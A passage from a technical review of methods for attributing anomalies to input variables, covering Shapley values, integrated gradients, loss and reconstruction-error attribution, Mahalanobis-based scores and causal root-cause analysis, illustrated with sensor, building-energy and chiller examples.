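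At exactly 24 degrees, both states are equally near. Sipple and Youssef discuss such a case, in which each baseline attributes the whole anomaly to a different variable. They call both attributions valid, which is mathematically right, but a technician choosing a part to replace needs to know which mode the device should have been in.

They also propose clustering the normal points and drawing baselines from each cluster, so that rare modes are represented. In an example with 36 VAV devices, this covered the normal region much better with less than half as many points. They prove that two baselines very close together give almost the same scores. Neither result helps to choose between distant modes.

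Using the nearest normal point as the baseline can obscure which variable moved most, even when the normal states don't form separate modes. If the office had used every setpoint between 18 and 26 degrees, the nearest normal state to a setpoint of 20 and a reading of 24 would be 22 for both. The setpoint would get half the attribution even though it never moved. The nearest point minimises the total change needed to reach a normal state, and that change may not reverse what the fault did. LC has a similar problem because it also looks for a small correction, but Sipple's method, unlike LC, always ends at a state that has occurred.

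More sensors make the problem less severe. Suppose four sensors normally agree, one of them reads 4 degrees too high, and the detector's score is the sum of their squared differences from the average. The nearest normal state has all four reading 1 degree above the correct value, and with that baseline the faulty sensor accounts for 75 per cent of the score.

A technician who knows that it is night can also restrict the baseline to normal night-time points. In the example with two modes, the anomaly is then attributed entirely to the reading at 24.5 degrees as well. This requires knowing which variables to trust. If the real fault were a clock that showed night during the day, restricting the baseline by hour would hide it.

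## The case for attributing the anomaly score instead of the prediction

Sipple's scores respond to an anomaly because IG divides the output of a detector, which measures abnormality, among the inputs. We can do the same with regression models, without a new attribution method, by dividing a quantity that grows with the deviation, such as the squared error or the negative log-likelihood, instead of the prediction. On this view, Shapley values and IG are sound tools for diagnosis, and the trouble comes from applying them to the wrong output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies explanation methods by the choices behind them, lists one such variant, LossSHAP, which divides the loss (the model's error on a particular case) where SHAP divides the prediction.

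### The squared error

Idé and Abe's theorems do not cover the squared error, r² = (y − f(x))², because y no longer cancels. Its slope with respect to input i is

∂(r²)/∂xᵢ = −2r × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The deviation r multiplies every slope, so at the test point the slopes are zero when the observation matches the prediction and otherwise grow with the deviation and change sign with it. But IG and the Shapley value also use the baseline, where the error is different.

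With baseline (0, 0), the model f = a + b predicts 3 at a = 2, b = 1. If the observed outcome is 6, the squared error is 36 with neither input present, 16 with only a, 25 with only b and 9 with both. Adding a lowers the error by 20 if a comes first and by 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −18. The same calculation gives −9 for b.

| Observed outcome | Squared error at the baseline | Squared error at the test point | Score of a | Score of b |
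|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 9 | −18 | −9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

IG gives the same scores, which now depend on the outcome, as intended. At y = 6, however, both inputs appear to reduce the error even though the observation is anomalous. They do reduce it relative to the baseline, because the baseline's prediction of 0 is even further from 6 than the prediction of 3 is. The normal outcome in the second row also gets non-zero scores. The scores add up to the squared error only in the last row, where the baseline fits the outcome perfectly.

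For a linear model with a single baseline, each of these scores equals the ordinary score for the prediction multiplied by f(x) + f(x′) − 2y. The ordinary scores here are (2, 1), and the multiplier is −9, −3 or 3, depending on the outcome y. The outcome changes the sign and size of all the scores but not which input has the largest score in magnitude, so an engineer who already had ordinary Shapley values would learn nothing new about which input to check first. With a nonlinear model or several baselines, the ranking can change.

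Requiring the baseline to fit the observed outcome does not determine which baseline to use. For y = 6, the inputs (4, 2), (5, 1) and (2, 4) all fit. They give scores of (6, 3), (9, 0) and (0, 9), so a accounts for two thirds, all or none of the squared error. The scores now depend on y, but they also still depend on the baseline. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that dividing a loss with the Shapley formula explains an error, but someone still has to choose the background distribution and the rule for absent variables. With a bell curve of constant width, using the negative log-likelihood instead does not help, because it only rescales every score by the same factor.

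### Two uses that avoid the problem

The baseline matters less if it stays the same over a long series of cases and the analyst looks only for changes in the scores. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model that predicts how long surgical procedures take, based on data covering 147,000 procedures and 2,185 variables. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

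The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, but the SHAP values of the loss for the room 6 variable changed clearly when it began. The same kind of plot showed an unplanned spike for general anaesthesia, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. This is good evidence that loss attribution can find a faulty input, because the cause was known in one case and confirmed in the other. But the signal was a change across many procedures, and the scores for a single procedure might not have revealed it.

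Loss attributions also separate cases by their outcomes, which attributions of the prediction cannot do. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) computed both kinds of attribution for a model of mortality risk, against the same 1,000 randomly chosen people. The loss attributions differed so much between people with different outcomes that the researchers plotted them separately.

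*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the actual outcome as the baseline. It divides the gap between forecast and actual loan losses among three component models, which forecast defaults, the loss after a default, and early repayments. The calculation starts with the actual values of all three quantities. A component counts as present when its forecast replaces the actual value, so the gap is zero when no component is present and reaches its full size when all three are.

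Suppose we forecast power use by assuming 2 heaters at 3 kilowatts each, but 3 heaters ran at 4 kilowatts each. The forecast was 6 kilowatts too low. The Shapley values attribute 3.5 kilowatts of that shortfall to the number of heaters and 2.5 to their power. This method doesn't require an invented baseline, but it does require both a forecast and an actual value for every component. In the office building, only the total power use has both.

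### Reconstruction errors

Many detectors have no separate outcome and instead try to reproduce all the variables at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the variables into a few weighted sums and rebuilds the originals from them. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network. Either model learns from normal data, so it should rebuild normal observations well and anomalies badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

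e(x) = Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of variable i. Because the sum has one term per variable, engineers often read the terms as attribution scores.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, warns that a large error on one variable may come from another variable. Suppose a is normally twice b. PCA then replaces each observation with the nearest point on the line a = 2b. If both variables should be 0 but the sensor for a reads 5, the nearest point is (4, 2). The squared error is 1 for a and 4 for b, so 80 per cent of the error is on b, the healthy variable, because a normally varies more than b and the reconstruction follows it more closely.

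An observation of (100, 50) would have no error, even if it lay far outside the normal range. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) examines the same failure in neural networks, which can reproduce some anomalies perfectly and so leave no error to attribute.

Takeishi's remedy is to compute Shapley values of the total error. The value function averages the error over the absent variables, given the values of the present ones. This conditional rule is usually hard to estimate, but probabilistic PCA makes it exact because it models the data as a multivariate normal distribution, which has known formulas for these averages.

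The test used 11 specifications, such as weight and engine size, of cars and trucks sold in 2004. PCA was fitted to 300 of the vehicles. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi took one of the other 87 and replaced one specification with the highest value among the 87, then repeated the trials with the lowest value. The table shows how often the changed specification had the largest score and how often it had one of the three largest.

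| Score | Highest value: first | Highest value: top three | Lowest value: first | Lowest value: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error | 31.6% | 60.5% | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Shapley value | 48.4% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 71.0% |

In one trial that changed a vehicle's weight, engine size had the largest individual error. Shapley values did clearly better overall, but ranked the wrong variable first in just over half of the trials. No method could have scored 100 per cent, because some vehicles already had the extreme value and so did not change. Takeishi also compared Shapley values with individual errors on ten public datasets. Among the anomalies, the median correlation between the two ranged from 0.657 to 0.985, so on some data the Shapley values add little to the individual errors.

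### Explaining an autoencoder one output at a time

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) kept the individual errors separate and tried to explain the source of each. Their method selects the variables with the largest errors, typically enough to cover 80 per cent of the total error. It then uses SHAP to explain each selected variable's rebuilt value in terms of the other variables. An input that pushes the rebuilt value away from the true one "contributes" to the anomaly, and an input that pushes it closer "offsets" the anomaly.

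They illustrate this with a large painkiller prescription. The scaled amount was 1, but the autoencoder reconstructed it as 0.01. The patient's age of 30, clean medical history and prescription five days earlier all lowered the reconstructed amount, so they were labeled as contributing to the anomaly. A recent car accident raised it, so it was labeled as offsetting the anomaly. As in Noorchenarboo and Grolinger's later work on energy forecasts, SHAP still divides a prediction among the inputs. The reconstruction error only affects which outputs are explained and how the inputs are labeled.

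To test the method, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million cases with six variables, where X₅ = X₁ + X₂ and X₆ = X₃ + X₄. They then built autoencoders by hand that reproduced normal cases perfectly. One version calculated X₅ from X₁ and X₂, another calculated X₁ as X₅ − X₂, and a third calculated X₂ as X₅ − X₁. If X₁ is 0.35 and X₂ is 0.24, but X₅ is 0.90 instead of 0.59, the first autoencoder has an error of 0.31 on X₅, the second on X₁, and the third on X₂. The fault is the same each time and the models are equally accurate on normal data, so where the error appears depends only on the internal arrangement of the network.

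Antwarg and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as correct if it named the set X₁, X₂ and X₅. The explanations for all but 7 of 5,000 anomalies met this criterion, and the other 7 did with a larger background sample. This is useful because it leads the engineer to the relation that broke down. It does not identify X₅ as the variable that changed, and no method could do so with only one relation among the three variables.

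A car manufacturer also tried the method on 15,000 warranty claims with about 1,000 variables each. Experts examined the 114 most anomalous claims, and in more than 85 per cent of these, the first one to three variables in the explanation accounted for the anomaly. The four experts who gave interviews found the explanations helpful. The trial included no comparison with other explanations of the same claims.

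Antwarg and colleagues also replaced the variables named in the explanations with their average values to check whether the anomaly score fell. For 400 credit card anomalies, the mean score fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with the variables chosen by SHAP, to 0.0189 with those chosen by LIME, and to 0.0181 with randomly chosen ones. SHAP did best, but replacing random variables achieved most of the same reduction.

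Antwarg and colleagues also tried SHAP on the total reconstruction error, as Takeishi did. In most cases, the variables with the highest SHAP scores were those with the highest individual errors. They found this reassuring, but it also means the extra calculation changed little. Takeishi suspected that SHAP's assumption of independent inputs is a weakness here, since a reconstruction error is informative only if the variables depend on each other.

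### How the baseline can hide the odd one out

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) shows by example how much Shapley values depend on the treatment of absent variables. Its anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the mean after allowing for the variables' spread and correlations. For multivariate normal data, this score equals twice the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant.

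We can think of the five variables in the example as sensors that normally almost agree. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The readings are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. Their squared distance is 44.9, far above 15.1, the cutoff that 99 per cent of normal observations fall below.

With the mean as baseline, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that the Shapley values have a simple formula:

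φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ ωⱼₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here μ is the mean and ωⱼₖ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which encodes the correlations. The formula is very fast to compute. But its first factor is zero for any sensor that reads exactly its mean, so the first sensor gets a score of 0 even though its reading is inconsistent with all the others. The sum in the formula is the slope of the negative log-likelihood. For the first sensor this slope is −15.1, the largest of the five in size, but the formula multiplies it by the sensor's distance from the mean, which is zero.

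Mayrhofer and Filzmoser state that setting absent variables to their means gives the same distance as using only the present variables. This is true only if the variables are uncorrelated. The fifth sensor alone is 2.5 standard deviations from its mean, a squared distance of 6.25. Setting the other four to their mean of 0 gives a squared distance of 50.3, more than for the actual readings, because the baseline creates a new anomaly in which one sensor is at 2.5 while the four correlated with it are at 0.

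Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also offer a second procedure, which flags suspicious variables step by step and compares each variable with the value expected from the unflagged ones. It flags the first two sensors, while the procedure based on the mean flags the other three. The example is invented, so nobody knows which sensors are faulty, but Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prefer to change as few values as possible, which favours the second procedure's result.

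### Searching for the most normal values

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, propose a rule for absent variables that needs neither a fixed baseline nor a conditional distribution. They point out that a distribution learned from normal data may be unreliable near an anomaly, which counts against Takeishi's earlier method. Instead, they let the absent variables take whatever nearby values make the observation look most normal:

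v(S) = min e(z), over all z close to x with z_S = x_S

The function e is the anomaly score, and z is a candidate observation that keeps the present variables at their observed values. So v(S) measures how anomalous the present variables are even when the other variables take the values that make the score as low as possible. Making another variable present leaves fewer candidates to search, so an exact minimum can only stay the same or rise. The exact Shapley values are therefore never negative, which avoids the puzzling signs in the squared-error example.

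For the five sensors, we can calculate these Shapley values exactly if we drop the requirement that z be close to x.

| Treatment of absent sensors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Set to the mean | 0 | −5.1 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 24.8 |
| Set to values expected from unflagged sensors | 34.9 | 7.1 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Set to the most normal values | 19.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 11.2 |

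The search ranks the first sensor highest without anyone having to decide beforehand which sensors to trust. The fifth sensor ranks second because its reading is the furthest from both the mean and the first sensor's reading.

In practice, it is hard to say how close z must be to x. Takeishi and Kawahara replace the strict limit with a penalty and minimise

e(z) + (γ / number of absent variables) × Σ dist(zᵢ, xᵢ)

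The sum runs over the absent variables, dist measures how far each has moved, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The value function is then the anomaly score at the resulting z, without the penalty. With 10 variables there are 1,024 groups, each requiring its own search, so the published algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. Run the search once with no variable held fixed, then once with each single variable held fixed. With 10 variables, this makes 11 searches.
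2. Draw a large number of random groups S, slightly more than 2,000 in the experiments.
3. For each group, keep the present variables as observed. Fill in the absent ones with the average of the results from step 1 for the members of S and for the search with nothing fixed.
4. Compute the anomaly score of each filled-in observation and find the Shapley values that best fit these scores by weighted least squares.

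On a breast cancer dataset with nine variables, the shortcut reduced the average time per observation from 278–1,070 seconds to 7–18 seconds, depending on the detector. The search needs an anomaly score with usable gradients, so it can't use detectors built from decision trees.

### What the experiments found

Takeishi and Kawahara took normal observations from six datasets with 6 to 274 variables and altered one variable in each, usually by one to two standard deviations. They used four detectors: a mixture of bell curves, two scores from an autoencoder, and DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a mixture. They rated each attribution method by its mean reciprocal rank. An explanation earns 1 if the altered variable ranks first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The table summarises the 24 combinations of dataset and detector.

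| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the most normal values | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| SHAP, eight nearest training points | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| IG, mean baseline | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| SHAP, eight cluster centres | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Correction alone | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

All these methods divide or reduce the same anomaly scores, so the differences come from how they treat absent variables. Replacing the cluster centres with the nearest training points doubled SHAP's median. Because the training data were all normal, this is some of the best evidence that the baseline should be a normal state close to the anomaly. The new method outperforms SHAP with nearby points slightly at the median and by more in the difficult cases. It also needs no training data once the detector exists.

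Takeishi and Kawahara also tested the simplest approach, which scores each variable separately. For the autoencoder, the score is each variable's own reconstruction error. This approach averaged 0.81 over the six datasets, against 0.83 for the new method, so the Shapley calculation added little. For the Gaussian mixture, the simple approach averaged 0.50 and the new method 0.77. Scoring each variable by its own distribution ignores correlations, so it misses a value that is unusual only in combination with others.

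DAGMM was the hardest detector to explain, and the new method scored only 0.17 on the dataset with 274 variables. The test may also be easier than real diagnosis, because the researchers altered only one variable, while many real faults affect several.

For real anomalies, Takeishi and Kawahara did not know which variables were at fault. They trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous cases and took the variable with the largest SHAP value as the right answer, keeping only cases where that value was at least twice the second largest. Three datasets had enough such cases. The new method and the correction alone both had a median score of 0.66, compared with 0.38 for IG. On Musk, a dataset of molecules, the new method scored between 0.01 and 0.14, while the correction alone scored about 0.64 with every detector. Takeishi and Kawahara could not explain this difference. One SHAP explanation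 is a weak standard for judging others, so this test is weaker evidence than the one with altered variables. They recommend combining several detectors and attribution methods, and warn that even this does not guarantee a correct interpretation.

### Comparison with likelihood compensation

The "correction alone" in these experiments is Takeishi and Kawahara's approximation of LC. It runs the search with no variable held fixed and reports how far each variable moved. LC and Takeishi and Kawahara's own method both search for a normal version of the observation, but LC reports the change in the units of the inputs and with a direction, while their method reports shares of the anomaly score, which show no direction.

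We can infer little about LC from the poor result for the correction alone. With a weak penalty and nothing held fixed, the search can move every variable towards the most typical observation. In the five-sensor example, it would set all the readings to 0, so the first sensor would again get a score of zero. LC holds the outcome y fixed, so there is no benefit to moving the inputs further once the prediction matches y.

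*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses ARCANA, a closer counterpart of LC for autoencoders. ARCANA looks for a correction to the observation that lets the autoencoder reconstruct the corrected version well, and a penalty on the corrections' absolute values keeps most of them at zero. The method averages the size of each variable's corrections over the anomaly period and reports the three variables with the largest averages as candidate causes. It suits faults that affect few variables, which is the assumption behind ARCANA.

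Other recent detectors explain anomalies with less computation. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports the slope of the log-density, which shows the direction to move each variable to make the observation more normal. For the five sensors, this would mean raising the first two and lowering the others, with the largest slope on the first. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a sensor's recent history with its median from the training data and checks how far the anomaly score falls. This reintroduces a fixed baseline, so the method would miss a sensor stuck at its median.

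Takeishi and Kawahara designed their value function for detectors that judge all the variables together, and it does not carry over easily to regression. In the squared-error example with f = a + b and y = 6, changing either input alone can bring the prediction to 6. If the search has no distance limit, v(S) is zero unless both inputs are present, and each gets half of the squared error of 9. A normal outcome of 3 correctly gives zero for both, but an outcome of 0 gives the same 4.5 each as an outcome of 6. With the office building's 12 inputs, every input that could eliminate the error by itself would get an equal share. To tell them apart, the method would need a penalty on distance, as in LC, or past data on which input values normally occur together.

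## The case that diagnosis needs a causal model

None of the methods so far uses information about which variables influence which. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* that we cannot find the root cause, meaning the mechanism that failed, without this information. A variable may stand out during an anomaly only because something else affects both it and the anomalous outcome. Even a variable that did contribute to the anomaly may stand out only because one of its own causes had an abnormal value. They make a similar objection to LC, whose corrections would change a model's prediction but might not repair the system.

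Three of the four researchers (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum) had earlier defended marginal Shapley values for explaining predictions. They object to using such scores for a different task, diagnosing anomalies.

### Noise terms in a chain

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A structural equation then gives each variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Suppose that the outdoor temperature a drives a building's cooling load b, which drives its power use c:

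a = Nₐ

b = a + N_b

c = b + N_c

All values are measured from their averages, and the three noise terms are independent, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A fault in the chiller raises N_b to 5, while the other two noise terms stay at 0.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviations from the average | 0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Noise term | 0 | 5 | 0 |

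Both b and c look abnormal, but c is exactly what one would expect from such a high cooling load. Only b has an abnormal noise term. We recover each noise term by subtracting what the variable's parents explain, so N_b is b − a = 5 and N_c is c − b = 0. Each noise term is a deviation in the sense used so far, where the model's inputs are the variable's direct causes. The causal approach computes this deviation for every variable in the graph instead of only for the final outcome. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, introduced the idea as a "conditional" outlier, a value that is unexpected given the variable's parents.

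### Shapley values over noise terms

Often several noise terms are unusual at once, and we want to know how much each contributed. Budhathoki and colleagues start from an anomaly score based on tail probability:

S(c) = −ln P(C ≥ c)

Here C is a random value of the variable under normal operation, so P(C ≥ c) is the probability of a value at least as high as the observed one. Any existing anomaly score can replace the raw value. Whatever the variable's units, a score of 7 means that a value at least as high as the observed one occurs about once in 1,100 cases under normal operation. In the chain, c = 5 has a score of 6.2.

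They then ask whether c would still have been this extreme if the mechanism at one variable had worked normally. To find out, they redraw that variable's noise term from its normal distribution, keep the other noise terms at their recovered values, and recalculate c from the equations. c reaches 5 about once in 3.5 million draws if we redraw only N_b, and half the time if we redraw only Nₐ.

The answer depends on which other noise terms have already been redrawn. Let I be the set of those terms and P_I the resulting probability of an event at least as extreme. The contribution of noise term j is

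C(j | I) = ln [ P_I / P_I∪{j} ]

and its Shapley value is the average over all orders of redrawing. In the chain, this gives 9.5 for b and −1.6 each for a and c, which add up to the anomaly score of 6.2. The negative scores arise because a and c have perfectly average noise. Once b is back to normal, random variation in a or c would make a high outcome more likely than their observed values do.

Shapley values over the measured variables cannot do this reliably. Suppose instead that the outdoor temperature was abnormal, so that Nₐ is 5 and the other noise terms are 0. All three variables then equal 5. A model that predicts c from a and b outputs b, so the marginal Shapley values are 0 for a and 5 for b, the same as when the chiller failed. The conditional rule gives a and b 2.5 each. Shapley values over the noise terms are 9.5 for a and −1.6 for each of the others.

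Using noise terms also avoids the dispute between the marginal and conditional rules. If the noise terms are independent, the two rules are identical, and redrawing one term never produces an impossible combination.

Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary shopping website that responds very slowly to one customer. The website depends on a shipping service, a buying service and a database, and all three are also slow for that customer. Their method attributes 58 per cent of the anomaly to the website itself, 40 per cent to the database, and 1 per cent each to the shipping and buying services, which were probably slow because they were waiting for the database.

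### How well it works with a known graph

To test the method, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations and at least 10 variables upstream of the target. They estimated the equations from 2,000 normal observations per graph. They created 10 anomalies in each graph by setting one to five noise terms to values of 3 to 5 standard deviations. On average, the causal method ranked the faults better than the comparison method, which orders variables by how far each lies from its mean. When they deleted 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the arrows before estimating the equations, the causal method got worse but never did worse than the comparison method.

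This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated equations had the linear form that the method assumed. It also did not include any of the attribution methods that the paper criticises.

The paper's real-world case is a river gauge in England just below where three rivers meet. Budhathoki and colleagues modeled the flow there as the sum of the three upstream flows plus noise, and used 3,267 daily measurements from 2010 to 2018 to learn what was normal. The method attributed four extreme flows in March 2019 almost entirely to the upstream rivers. This is sensible, but it was already clear from the raw measurements. The method could not identify rain, presumably the actual cause, because it can only attribute anomalies to variables in the graph.

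For the office building, a graph of the 12 inputs and power use would also leave out the holiday, and the method would attribute the deviation to the noise term of power use.

Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2024) give the method, which they call "Counterfactual", a tougher test in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*. On simulated data from a retail business with a known causal graph, it ranked the true cause first in 88 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the type of anomaly. On PetShop, a set of 68 faults that researchers introduced into a cloud application, it was right in 0 to 57 per cent of cases across six settings, and a simple ranking by correlation did better in all six.

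PetShop has few normal records, many missing values and only an approximate graph based on the calls between services. So the method seems to work very well when its assumptions hold, but using a poor causal model can give worse diagnoses than using no causal model.

### Recovering the noise terms

Even a correct graph does not determine the structural equations. Orchard and colleagues mention two systems with on-off variables x and y. In one, y is a fair coin toss that ignores x. In the other, a fair coin toss decides whether y copies x or does the opposite. Both systems produce the same data, with y on half the time whatever x is. But x contributes nothing to y in the first system, while in the second, y would have flipped if x had been different and the coin had landed the same way.

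Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge this but say that further assumptions can determine the equations. The usual assumption is that noise is added, as in the chain. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2022) instead assumes linear equations and non-Gaussian noise to recover the noise terms, then computes Shapley values over them for each patient.

Any such assumption is more likely to fail for anomalies because they lie where normal data are scarce. Suppose power use c levels off at 3 when the cooling load is very high. A straight line fitted to ordinary days predicts 5, so N_c appears to be −2 and the method wrongly finds something unusual in c.

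Orchard and colleagues offer a partial way to do without the equations. If we keep the observed values upstream of a point and redraw everything downstream, ordinary conditional probabilities are enough. A fault that dominates in every order will also dominate in the orders that follow this pattern, so the method helps to find a single large fault, though not to divide an anomaly among several.

*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) criticizes the original method for looking for faults in the variables and not in the connections between them. The original method can still find the variable that a changed connection affects. For example, if the effect of a on b doubles, then a = 3 leads to b = 6, and the recovered N_b is 3 instead of 0. But if b has several parents, the method does not identify which connection changed, so the 2023 paper assigns scores to the connections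 too.

### The noise distribution is still a baseline

Redrawing a noise term requires a distribution, which acts as a baseline. Suppose both the weather and the chiller are unusual, with Nₐ = 3 and N_b = 4. If N_b normally has a standard deviation of 1, b gets the higher score. But if the records include earlier chiller faults that raise the estimated standard deviation to 2, a gets the higher score.

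This baseline is easier to justify than an average input because it describes how each variable normally behaves given its causes. For example, it accounts for differences between day and night if the graph includes their effects. But someone still has to decide which records count as normal.

The tail probability adds a complication of its own. *Root Causal Inference from Single Cell RNA Sequencing with the Negative Binomial* (2023) objects that the method explains symptoms worse than the patient's own, because the event includes every outcome beyond the observed one. An example in the appendix of Budhathoki and colleagues shows why this matters. Let y = 100x + N_y, where x and N_y both have a standard deviation of 1 and both happen to equal 3, so y is 303. Setting N_y to 0 would only lower y to 300, yet x and N_y get equal scores. Replacing either with a normal draw makes it equally unlikely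 that y reaches 303. (A slip in the paper's algebra hides this equality.)

Budhathoki and colleagues suggest counting slightly smaller values as the same event, but decide against it to avoid adding another setting. They argue that the problem fades as the number of variables grows. However, their simulations ranked the true causes by the size of their effect on the target, an intuition that this example contradicts.

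### When the graph is incomplete or unknown

Causal graphs of large systems are seldom known in full. Orchard and colleagues try to diagnose anomalies without the full graph, using the principle that weak anomalies rarely cause much stronger ones. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) develops the theory behind this principle. With tail-probability scores, an anomaly that scores 3 should cause one that scores 8 in at most about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, of cases.

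Their first method, Smooth Traversal, needs the graph but not the equations. It selects the variable whose anomaly score most exceeds that of its highest-scoring parent. In the chain, the scores of a, b and c are 0.7, 8.5 and 6.2. The score rises by 7.8 from a to b and falls from b to c, so the method correctly selects b.

Score Ordering doesn't even need the graph. It lists the variables with the highest scores and limits the probability that the list misses the root cause to

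n × d × e^(−Δ)

where n is the number of variables, d is the largest number of parents that any variable has, and Δ is the gap between the highest score and the highest score left off the list. For the chain, a list with only b has a limit of 31 per cent, while a list with b and c has a limit of 0.1 per cent.

These guarantees assume a single fault and a graph with at most one route between any two variables. Control systems often break the second condition. Suppose a boiler adjusts its output to the cold outside to keep the room temperature steady. Output then varies much more than room temperature. If the cold has a standard deviation of 3 and each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, a boiler fault of size 6 moves output only 1.9 standard deviations from its average but moves room temperature 4.2. Both methods would pick room temperature as the root cause, even though the fault is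 in the boiler. Orchard and colleagues argue that such cases are rare in large graphs, but boiler controls are designed to produce them.

In simulations with 50 variables and mostly nonlinear equations, Smooth Traversal performed about as well as the counterfactual method, and Score Ordering did worse. Both graph-based methods tolerated errors fairly well. When the number of wrong arrows in the graph equalled the number of true ones, they still ranked the fault first in about 60 to 70 per cent of trials. The retail data gave a different picture:

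| Anomaly | Counterfactual | Smooth Traversal | Score Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive discounts | 89% | 4% | 4% |
| Fulfilment costs | 98% | 28% | 94% |
| Product returns | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| Shipping disruption | 94% | 27% | 95% |

On PetShop, Score Ordering gave the true cause the highest score in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, but many other variables often tied with it. When ties were broken at random, its success rate fell to between 6 and 13 per cent. The ties arise because a score estimated from k records cannot exceed ln k. With 100 records the limit is 4.6, so b and c in the chain would probably tie. A list of ten suspects does not identify the cause, though Orchard and colleagues point out that it can still save an engineer time.

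The method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) also needs no graph and allows feedback loops, but it assumes linear equations. It multiplies the anomalous observation by the inverse covariance matrix of the normal data. For bell-curve data, this gives the slope of the negative log-likelihood, which also appears in Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's formula. In the chain, the result is −5 for a, 5 for b and 0 for c. Schkoda and Janzing prove that, apart from ordinary noise, only root causes and their parents stand out in the result. They then remove variables whose values are normal, which eliminates a and leaves b. In a feedback loop, the fault can make a parent abnormal too, so the parent may stay on the list.

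For simulated systems of 100 variables, the faster version took under 2 seconds on average. An earlier method that also assumes linear equations took more than three hours and was less accurate. On most real datasets, the new method did about as well as ranking variables by how abnormal they were, but it was clearly better on gene data from 57 patients with inherited diseases. The new method can also miss faults that cancel out. If one fault raises a by 1 and another lowers b by 1, b looks normal, so the method leaves it off the list.

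A faulty sensor is a different problem because its error does not spread. If the sensor for b reads 5 too high while the cooling load is normal, c stays at 0. The recovered noise terms are then 5 for b and −5 for c, as if two mechanisms had failed in opposite directions. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes measurement errors from failed mechanisms. An engineer needs this distinction to decide whether to replace the sensor or repair the chiller.

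## Does accounting for the deviation change the diagnosis?

The theorems on deviation-agnostic methods prove that Shapley values, IG and LIME give the inputs the same scores whatever the outcome. But an engineer who takes the deviation into account may still check the same variables. Most of the evidence on this comes from Idé and Abe, who compared LC and its probabilistic version, GPA, with the older methods on real data.

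| Data | Outcome | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 442 patients | disease progression | neural network |
| Boston, 506 districts | median house price | random forest |
| California, 20,640 districts | median house value | gradient boosted trees |
| Office building, one month of hourly readings | power use | commercial tool |

For the three public datasets, Idé and Abe trained a model on 80 per cent of the cases, ranked the rest by anomaly score and explained the most anomalous ones. Their comparison methods were LIME, IG, EIG, the Shapley value and the Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between an input and its mean. The Z-score uses neither the model nor the outcome. Nobody knows why these patients and districts were anomalous, so the tests can show whether the methods agree but not which is right.

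### The most anomalous cases

The diabetes patient with the highest anomaly score had a high body-mass index, but the disease had progressed much less than the model predicted. All the attribution methods ranked body-mass index and s5, a blood measurement, as the top contributors, but the signs differed. GPA gave body-mass index a score of −0.81 and s5 a score of −0.55, and LC also gave both a large negative score. LIME, IG, EIG and the Shapley value gave body-mass index a positive score.

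The signs differ because the scores measure different quantities. The positive scores describe the prediction, which rises with body-mass index, while LC's negative score means that a lower body-mass index would have fitted the observed outcome better. All the scores are consistent with a high body-mass index having led the model to predict a worse course than the patient had. LC's sign follows from LIME's slope and the fact that the outcome was below the prediction.

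Idé and Abe consider the negative score more useful because it suggests how the patient's situation "could be changed for the better", but that reading seems mistaken because the patient was already doing better than predicted. The score means that such mild progression would have been normal in a slimmer patient. It doesn't show what this patient should do.

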